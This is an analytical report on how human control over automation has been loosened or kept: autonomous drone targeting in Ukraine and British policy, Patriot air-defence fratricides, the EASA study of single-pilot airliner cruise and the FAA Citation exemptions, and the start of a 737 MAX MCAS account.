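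Britain changed its prime minister once and its defence secretary twice that summer (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). In its answer to a parliamentary question on October 20, the new government promised "safe, legal and ethical" military AI but did not mention human involvement (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). The question was about international cooperation and the answer was short, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

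### Why a drone may have to finish its attack alone

Carns and other officials base their arguments mainly on the war in Ukraine. UK Defence Journal's *Carns warns NATO must rewire for drone war at Riga summit* quotes Carns as saying that 12,000 drones were in the air within 24 hours during one recent battle. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, that drones now carry out nearly all battlefield strikes.

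A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. The enemy tries to jam the link, and jamming is most effective at the end of the flight, when the drone is close to the jammer. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so if the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 100 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal arrives 10,000 times stronger. Good antennas and changes of frequency help the pilot, but hills and buildings can also block the link as the drone descends.

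Engineers on both sides have responded with terminal guidance. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the video, and a small computer on the drone follows that patch of the image and steers towards it, so the drone can complete the attack even if its link to the pilot fails. Russia and Ukraine have so far used machine vision at scale only for this last stage, according to *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation published by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza.

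The pilot still decides what to attack and when, but loses the chance to call the attack off. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target or for a soldier to surrender.

The military benefit seems large. In a 2025 report for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar estimated that drones able to guide themselves hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for those that depend on manual control and a stable link. These figures don't measure whether a computer would have chosen the right target.

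Jamming is also not a decisive reason to remove the pilot, because both armies fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. A radio jammer cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. An army that wants to strike farther away, or to launch many drones with few pilots, will still want autonomy, but it would be giving up human control to gain range or numbers.

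### Which claims of full autonomy have evidence behind them

Many reports go further and describe drones that select their own targets. A senior British military official told a London audience in December 2025 that machines were "already hunting humans" in Ukraine, the Financial Times reported. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described drones there as "increasingly able" to choose targets when jamming cuts them off.

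Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can search for and strike infantry and 47 categories of military equipment, according to the Financial Times. This capability does not show whether crews normally let the drone strike without confirming the target. The newspaper is more cautious about Russia's Lancet drones, which it says are thought to strike autonomously, with an unclear level of human involvement.

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators concluded from several pieces of evidence that the drones were fully autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the about six in the group transmitted a radio signal. Each contained an Nvidia minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer in the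 drone that struck was unencrypted, so experts could see stored images of the terrain for navigation and code that indicated what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to attack.

This is fairly good evidence that nobody steered the drones at the end, though it comes from one side in the war. New York Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the paper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed people, and the account of the code depends on the Ukrainian experts.

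Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, overstate the case when they describe the weapon as having "no human involvement". In the investigators' reconstruction, a person programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as the gas station, and the drone's software then chose what to hit there, perhaps the propane tanks.

The distinction matters for Britain because its policy accepts setting limits beforehand as a form of human involvement. British lawyers would presumably say that sending a drone to a gas station full of civilians was not appropriate in any context. But that objection depends entirely on the word "appropriate", and a government willing to stretch it could describe this attack as having human involvement.

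CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering shrapnel. A remotely piloted drone could have done the same, so the deaths are little evidence of how well the software chose its target.

Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. By late August, no deaths from those attacks had been reported. An accident in Latvia may be another case. On May 7, 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility struck a Latvian one instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was also considering whether the drones had lost their way under jamming and then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves.

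That theory remains unproven. If it is right, the software correctly recognised an oil facility without determining which country it was in, and better image recognition would not solve that problem.

### Approval when there is no time to judge

A person can have the power to approve every strike but too little time to use it well. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation said that DELTA, the military's digital system for planning and directing fire, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, which works out to one every 43 seconds at the peak.

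Like the count of American strikes on Iran, this total doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each decision. A pilot who has followed one truck for five minutes may know a good deal about it.

Haste is probably a greater danger at headquarters, where a few people work through a long list. The American war with Iran is a better example of this than Ukraine. According to the Bloomberg investigation quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, more than a thousand potential targets had to be reassessed and approved within days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. A single team working for five days without a break would have had about seven minutes for each target. Several teams would have had longer, but each target might also have needed more than one check.

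Britain wants to speed up the same work. It is spending £1.8 billion on a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* reports that the project's leaders want it to work "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries". Separately, the Army has hired 26 companies to develop software for the "Decide" stage of targeting, the stage where humans are supposed to exercise judgment.

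One of the project's principles is that assurance, legalities, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo", according to the UK Defence Journal. Software that automatically displays every nearby hospital could meet that standard by making a decision both quicker and more lawful. But a legal adviser who asks for another hour to check an old record would fail it, even if the record turned out to be wrong. The think tank RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* singles out the principle and recommends balancing speed with legal and ethical safeguards.

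Chris Cole, director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting "significantly erodes human oversight" and will inevitably kill more civilians. His claim about oversight is plausible, but his prediction of more civilian deaths needs evidence, because a faster system could also give people more information about each target.

The law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to make sure the target is military, as Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* explains. But what is feasible depends on the time available, so an army that designs its headquarters around speed has partly decided in advance how much checking will be feasible.

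Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* argues that speed is forcing people out of decisions, "not because anyone has chosen this" but because hypersonic missiles and swarms arrive too fast. That is true of a crew with a missile seconds away, but an attacker choosing which gas station to strike usually has more time and can often wait.

### Air defence as a precedent

Automatic air defences that fire faster than people can think have been in use for more than 20 years, and one estimate found them in 89 countries, according to POST. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), published with Drone Wars UK, that these systems had already made minimal human control normal while diplomats were debating future weapons.

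According to Bode and Watts, engineers automated one function after another, each for a good reason, until the operator's main task was to supervise the machine and occasionally veto it. They say militaries came to treat that role as acceptable because they were already using it, though no government ever decided that a few seconds at a screen was enough human control. Bode and Watts think meaningful control requires an operator to understand how the system selects targets, understand the surrounding situation, and be able to question what the machine proposes. They find that air-defence crews have often lacked some of these.

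In 2017 the Ministry of Defence wrote that its weapons would always be under human control. By then the Royal Navy had long carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, so the ministry can't have meant that a person would approve every shot.

Such control failed badly during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors, either automatically or after an operator approves. On March 23, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen.

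The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the sky. Although a human was in the loop, all three of Bode and Watts's conditions were compromised.

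On April 2 another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the battery, which was in automatic mode, fired without an order to fire. In a third incident, a Patriot radar was tracking an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar.

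A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the campaign had involved about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. At that ratio, even software that misread only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be about friendly aircraft. The task force concluded that operators needed more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

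Defenders of automatic air defence can reply that it works under narrow conditions, protecting one place for short periods against fast objects that look unlike most other things in the sky. Directive 3000.09 exempts some of these weapons from senior review for similar reasons.

The reply works for Phalanx but is weak when applied to weapons that search for targets on land. The Patriot's mission in 2003 was narrow too. Its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the skies over Iraq were full of friendly aircraft, and the software's assumptions no longer fitted. A drone searching for vehicles or infantry has a much harder task, because the trucks it finds may belong to farmers and the soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. If the easier task went wrong when conditions changed, the harder one needs more testing, and a long history of automatic air defence cannot replace that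 testing.

Bode and Watts are less convincing if they imply that air defence caused the present loosening of human control. Jamming and the supply of cheap computers would have pushed armies towards autonomous drones anyway. But old weapons do make new ones easier to justify, and Carns used this argument when he cited missiles already in British service.

### Battlefield need and evidence of correct targeting

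Carns's reason for removing the human was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He may well be right that Britain needs drones that can operate without one, since a drone that became useless whenever Russia jammed it would be a poor purchase. But that need is not evidence that the drones would attack the right targets.

Evidence on that point would be error rates, measured by testing how often the software attacks something it should have left alone, under jamming, with decoys and with civilians nearby. Hit rates and daily totals don't measure this, because both count a precise strike on the wrong truck as a success. By the 3/n rule, a developer who wanted 95% confidence that a drone selects the wrong target less than once in 1,000 times would need about 3,000 varied trials without an error. That is a lot of work, but much of it could use recorded video, and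 it is far less than the hundreds of millions of miles of driving that Kalra and Paddock calculated for cars.

Britain now has a source of such video. On August 24, 2026, it became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its military AI on battlefield data, Cole and Wilkinson report. They want the government to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it uses these systems. Britain will need to use the data carefully, because footage from attack drones probably shows more of what pilots chose to strike than of what they decided to spare. A model trained on it could learn to recognize a tank but learn little about when to hold fire.

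The ministry does not appear to have published any such error rates, with the 2022 policy or since. It may hold classified results for particular weapons. Most of what the public knows about autonomous targeting in Ukraine comes from the armies using it, their suppliers, and investigators working for one side.

On the public record, the wording of Britain's pledge weakened when it went from guaranteeing human control to promising "context-appropriate" involvement. The best defence of the change is that the old guarantee was never literally true, since Phalanx could already fire by itself, so a vaguer promise was at least more honest. The ministry could also have been honest by listing the defensive weapons it meant to exempt and keeping the guarantee for everything else.

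Relaxing human control is easier to justify for terminal guidance, because a person still selects the target and the machine takes over only for seconds. The evidence that it hits what the pilot marked is also directly relevant to its task. That evidence does not show whether a drone can reliably select targets itself.

The task force's call for more operator control after the Patriot shootings is the clearest attempt in these cases to reverse the weakening of human control. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has publicly tightened its rules since the strikes in Zaporizhzhia and Latvia. Britain signed its agreement with the Avengers labs seven weeks after the Zaporizhzhia attack, on the day the New York Times published its investigation.

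## Airliner cockpits: from five crew members to two, and the refusal to go to one

In the early 1950s a long-haul airliner could carry a flight crew of five: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Two pilots now do all of that work with the help of automation. Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit for part of a long flight. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study concluding that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots there.

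The commitment to two pilots is a legally binding staffing rule. According to EASA, European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. American rules set the same minimum for airlines. A manufacturer that wants to loosen this rule has to persuade a civilian regulator first, unlike the armies that want autonomous drones.

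### What the autopilot does and what it leaves to the pilots

An autopilot compares the aircraft's measured attitude, heading and altitude with target values and moves the control surfaces to reduce any difference. An autothrottle does the same for speed by adjusting engine power. Both can take their targets from a flight management computer, which the pilots program with the route before departure. Pilots usually engage the autopilot soon after take-off, and it can follow the route to the destination and land there if the airport is suitably equipped.

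The pilots still decide whether the route makes sense. They avoid storms, talk to controllers, lower the flaps and wheels, deal with failures and choose another airport if something goes wrong. They also watch the automation steer, which puts them on the loop for that task, but they remain in the loop for decisions such as where to divert.

### How five became two

Airlines removed the radio operator first, once voice radio was clear enough for pilots to talk to the ground themselves. Until then, long-distance radio had required someone who could send and read Morse code. Navigators had worked out positions over the ocean from the stars and radio signals. In the 1960s and 1970s airlines replaced them with Doppler radar and then with inertial navigation, which tracks an aircraft's position by measuring its accelerations since departure.

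The flight engineer sat at a side panel and managed the fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure. Until 1965, American rules required one on any airliner heavier than 80,000 pounds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then replaced the weight limit with a workload test. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists what the European version of that test covers today: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions. Equipment that takes over enough of this work can justify a smaller crew.

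The FAA approved the Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots in the 1960s, though union agreements kept a third crew member in some airlines' 737s for years. By 1980 manufacturers were designing larger jets that two people could fly, and the FAA had approved the DC-9-80, a stretched DC-9, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, threatened a nationwide stoppage.

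President Reagan responded in March 1981 by appointing a task force of three: a former head of the FAA, an Air Force general and a NASA test pilot. They had 120 days to decide whether two people could fly the new jets safely. The union argued that a third person could watch for other aircraft in crowded skies, share the work when a system failed, and help if a pilot fell ill. It also distrusted the FAA's way of measuring workload, which relied heavily on the judgment of test pilots. Both sides had a financial interest in the outcome, since smaller crews would mean fewer jobs for union members and lower wage bills for the airlines.

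The task force heard both sides, reviewed how the FAA had approved the DC-9-80, and compared the accident records of jets with two and three crew members. By then, airlines had been flying two-crew jets for some 15 years and had completed millions of flights with them. The task force found no sign that a third crew member had made flying safer. In July it concluded that safety did not justify adding a third crew member to the DC-9-80, and that two people could also safely fly the coming generation of jets if those aircraft passed certification.

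The comparison was imperfect, because the two groups of jets differed in design and in the routes they flew. But the evidence came from real flights with the smaller crew, and the people who judged it worked for neither the airlines nor the union. A 1978 collision had also weakened the argument that a larger crew keeps a better lookout. A Boeing 727 hit a small plane over San Diego after the three crew members and an off-duty captain in the 727's cockpit had lost sight of it.

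Relaxing the crew requirement to two pilots was justified. The union had agreed to abide by the result, and Boeing converted 767s that it had already started building with a flight engineer's panel to two-pilot cockpits. Ansett, an Australian airline, still ordered its 767s with the panel because its unions insisted, and this labour agreement preserved the flight engineer's job for years after the safety argument for it had failed.

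### The proposal to leave one pilot awake

Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations", according to Travel Tomorrow. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would leave to rest while the other flew alone. Airlines now put a third or fourth pilot on very long flights so that everyone can sleep, and this arrangement could let them carry fewer pilots.

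The step would turn a rest that tired crews take occasionally into a routine part of the flight, and make it more than three times as long. It looks small because pilots already nap under a practice called controlled rest. One pilot may sleep for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then needs 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. In the version that researchers tested for EASA, the rest lasted 150 minutes and the resting pilot was away from the cockpit.

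EASA seemed to expect the change to happen. In December 2023, about 18 months before the study ended, it issued terms of reference for a rulemaking task called "Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations". The study's conclusion is more credible because it was unwelcome to an agency already preparing for the change.

### What the EASA study tested

A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre did the work, which Zon and Roelen (2025) describe in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. The researchers took about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to an engine fire, and asked what would change in each if one pilot were alone. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots, and two simulator experiments. The first experiment covered sleepiness and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator, and the second covered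 normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator.

The most obvious danger of flying with one pilot is that the pilot becomes incapacitated. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American accident data for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. In charter and other on-demand flying, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights.

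Partial incapacitation is probably much more common. In the survey, pilots reported noticing a subtle problem in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would happen in about one of every 200 rest periods of 150 minutes. The estimate is rough because pilots chose whether to answer and their reports seem to include ordinary tiredness. But only a second person in the cockpit would have noticed most of these cases.

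In an older simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to detect a pilot's subtle incapacitation. Zon and Roelen think a machine would have to do about as well, and they found none that could. Cameras that track the eyes may struggle with sunglasses and changing light. A system that looks for strange control inputs has few inputs to check in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but that interval is ten times as long as the 90 seconds, and cargo flights have no flight attendants.

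Fatigue makes this worse. In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep, and the pilots flying alone said they were bored throughout. Automation complacency seems likely in these conditions, and there is no second pilot to notice it.

The resting pilot is a weak backup at first, because *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The study's experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the simulated engine fire began. Crews did say they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. In the failure experiment, most participants also had difficulty following the rule that a newly woken pilot should wait before helping.

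If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask.

The last big loss is cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's actions. One pilot in the A350 simulator, dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin, chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and nobody caught the mistake until the second pilot returned. One error in a small experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, but Zon and Roelen had found no technology or procedure to replace cross-checking.

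The lone pilot also could not leave the seat to use the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits, which is shorter than the rest period.

### What the finding means

The researchers concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA put it slightly more cautiously, adding that the comparison used current cockpits as its reference and held within the limits of the research. Both statements mean that evidence of equal safety was missing, not that one-pilot cruise would cause more accidents.

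Zon and Roelen write repeatedly that they could not judge the planned support systems because the manufacturers had given them no details. The manufacturers could fairly complain that the study assessed their idea without their best equipment, but they had the chance to supply the details. Airbus, Dassault and Embraer all sat on the project's consultation group, alongside pilots' unions (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*).

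Ferraiuolo also reports that EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their website and kept them away from public events, because the subject had become so sensitive. This was a poor way to build trust, although EASA did publish the results in detail.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, called the push for fewer crew "commercially driven", according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. That is probably right, but the savings are less certain than the association implies. Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and saw no sign that regulators would do so.

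### What EASA wants first, and what happened in 2026

EASA has not ruled out having a single pilot at the controls. It wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the pilots' alertness, detects incapacitation and guards against security threats. These technologies must first prove beneficial on ordinary flights with two pilots.

The security condition has a precedent in the Germanwings crash of March 2015, when the first officer locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. EASA recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, then softened the advice the following year.

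It makes sense to test new equipment with two pilots present before testing it with one. If an alertness monitor misses a drowsy pilot, the other pilot can notice, and the failure can be recorded without causing an accident. The equipment may also help two-pilot crews, who are not always alert either. In January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air A320 in Indonesia slept at the same time for 28 minutes. Two-pilot flights can't show everything, though, because a pilot may behave differently alone at three in the morning than with a colleague watching.

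EASA has also postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. None of the 15 new actions in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* concerns one-pilot flying. In June 2026 the agency extended its AI guidance to more advanced automation, including operations where the human user may be remote or absent, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. That guidance covers aviation AI in general and does not change the crew rule.

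The European Union still offers public money, through a research call, for cockpit technology that a single pilot can control without a human co-pilot on board, according to CORDIS's *Next generation aircraft autonomy technologies for cockpit / pilot assistance applications*. The unions evidently expect another attempt to reduce crews. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation brought cabin crew, controllers and engineers into the pilots' campaign against reduced crews, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

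### Two pilots with less practice

A rule about the number of pilots does not protect their skill, because an airline can keep two people in the cockpit for decades while both fly by hand less and less.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested how well 126 randomly selected airline pilots could fly an approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did, so a veteran captain may fly worse by hand than a junior colleague who has practised more recently.

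Pilots who rely on automation may lose the thinking skills needed for manual flight faster than they lose the ability to handle the aircraft. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse. A regulator who tested only whether pilots could hold a heading would miss most of these problems.

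Monitoring suffers too. In a 1993 laboratory study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. They caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The volunteers were not airline pilots, and the system failed far more often than a real autopilot. But real autopilots are also very consistent, and the volunteers missed more faults when the system was consistent.

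The second pilot is not a perfect check either. For a 2010 NASA report, Dismukes and Berman observed crews on 60 airline flights and recorded 899 departures from procedure, about 15 per flight. The crews did not catch most of them, though nearly all were harmless. The manufacturers could reasonably argue that a replacement for cross-checking only has to match this human performance.

The loss of Air France 447 on June 1, 2009 combined these weaknesses. The A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls.

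The readings were wrong for less than a minute, and keeping the nose and engine power roughly where they were would have kept the aircraft flying. Instead the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three recognised the stall in time. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people aboard died.

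French investigators reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the reading, and sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Lack of practice is therefore only part of the explanation, but the crew did have to take over a task in an emergency that they had almost never done.

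In 2013 the FAA and EASA both recommended, but did not require, that airlines let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew manually. Since March 2019 the FAA has required American airline pilots to practise handling stalls and unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator. They can't easily practise flying by hand on the job, because under the rules the autopilot is expected to hold the height at most cruising altitudes.

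### Where evidence favoured the machine: fog

Pilots do not always make a flight safer by taking control. In the thickest fog in which airliners may land, a pilot can see about 75 metres ahead, which an aircraft touching down at 135 knots covers in about a second.

British engineers began working on automatic landing in the 1940s. The aircraft follows two radio beams, one marking the runway's centre line and the other the angle of descent. A radio altimeter measures its height over the last few feet so that the autopilot can raise the nose. A Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers at London's Heathrow airport in June 1965. British authorities did not let airlines depend on the system in dense fog until the 1970s.

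The engineers wanted no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, about ten times better than pilots were achieving. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would have taken 30 million landings without a fatal accident. They instead measured how real landings scattered around the target, calculated how often one would miss the runway, and worked out the risk of equipment failure separately.

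The Trident had three autopilot channels, and two could outvote a faulty third. Suppose each channel has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or three in 100 million, which is within the limit. This estimate depends heavily on independence, because a design error shared by all three channels would defeat the voting. Engineers therefore had to look for shared faults as well as count failures of individual parts.

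In the worst visibility, pilots now normally have to let the autopilot land the plane. They monitor the approach and can abandon it. These landings are allowed only with approved aircraft, trained crews and properly equipped runways.

### Where evidence favoured the machine: collisions

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS or ACAS, which queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will come too close. If a collision threatens, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate, ordering one crew to climb and the other to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite of what it was ordered to do.

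On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tu-154 and a DHL cargo jet were converging over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, the Russian jet's collision-avoidance system issued a command to climb, while the DHL jet's issued a command to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

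International guidance did not make clear to the crew which instruction took precedence, and the Tu-154's manual gave great weight to the controller. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, and Japan had asked for clearer rules. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow the system's command even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

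The new rule reduced the pilot's discretion because the two systems coordinate with each other within seconds, whereas a controller works from radar pictures that are a few seconds old and may not know what commands the systems have issued. Engineers later changed the software so that it could reverse its commands more reliably when one crew disobeyed. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* reports that the European Union amended its rules in 2025 to permit a newer system, ACAS Xa.

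The Überlingen collision is also a warning about one-pilot cruise. The controller was covering two workstations alone because his colleague was resting. His managers had tolerated the practice for years, and it had presumably seemed safe on earlier quiet nights.

### Who had to prove it

Accident statistics alone could hardly have settled the argument over one-pilot cruise. If airlines have one fatal accident in every five million flights, it would take 15 million flights with one-pilot cruise and no fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that the practice is no worse. Critics would have just as much trouble showing that it is worse, so whichever side has to supply the proof is likely to lose. EASA asked for an equivalent level of safety before any change, so the missing evidence counted against the manufacturers.

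In 1984, however, the FAA began granting exemptions that let one person fly certain Cessna Citations, business jets approved for two pilots. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency responded to safety concerns by saying it had no data specifically showing that safety would suffer. It also expected the exemptions to produce useful data.

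The exemptions lasted more than 40 years. In 2024 the FAA began checking whether the training companies that held them followed the conditions, and found incomplete records, improper tests and some falsified documents. Of 14 companies in one category, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get an extension. The agency also reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that the exempted jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations designed for a single pilot. It ended the exemptions in September 2026.

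That figure is weaker than it looks. Both groups had one pilot, so the comparison does not measure what a second pilot would have added. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that industry groups have asked for the underlying data. But the FAA could have collected better figures at any time since 1984, and nobody had much reason to press for them while the exemptions were in force.

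The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, has since supported exploring another route back to single-pilot flying, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026). It would use a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modified aircraft. An applicant normally has to show that the modified design meets the safety rules, so the burden of proof would at least fall on the people who want the change.

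Requiring proof that automation is as safe as people can delay equipment that would be safer. Automatic landing suggests that engineers can meet this requirement when they open their designs to scrutiny and accept narrow limits at first. The requirement also depends on a regulator that examines the proof closely, and with the 737 MAX the FAA left much of that work to Boeing.

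## Boeing's 737 MAX: automation that outgrew its safety review

The FAA approved the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of Boeing's best-selling jet, in March 2017. By then the agency had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the safety rules. The MAX carried new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

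The most detailed account of how Boeing developed MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its adjectives therefore warrant some caution, but it quotes Boeing's emails at length, and its main technical findings match those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, and an international panel of regulators (JATR).

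### The promise of final authority

Boeing sold its cockpits partly on a promise of human control. In a July 2000 news release, Boeing (2000) described its belief that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". Technology was supposed to help pilots rather than replace them.

On modern Airbus jets, computers carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces and normally block any that would take the aircraft outside set limits, such as a bank steeper than 67 degrees. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* calls these "hard" limits and notes that the crew cannot select the mode that removes them. Boeing's computer-controlled jets resist such commands, but a pilot can override them by pushing or pulling hard enough.

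Both approaches are defensible, since Airbus's limits protect against pilot error and Boeing's approach protects against computer error. The 737 was an older design with a mechanical link between the pilots' controls and the tail, so its pilots had even more reason to expect final control of the plane.

### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. It decided to put larger engines on the 737 because it believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the engines had to go further forward and higher up, where they tended to raise the nose further when it was already high. In one test manoeuvre, a steep high-speed turn, pilots pulling back on the control column felt its resistance slacken, but FAA rules required a smooth response. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, and when these did not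 solve the problem, it turned to software.

MCAS worked in a loop:

1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.
2. If the angle was too high while the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. A pilot could stop and reverse this movement with thumb switches on the control column.
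4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could act again if the sensor still showed a high angle.

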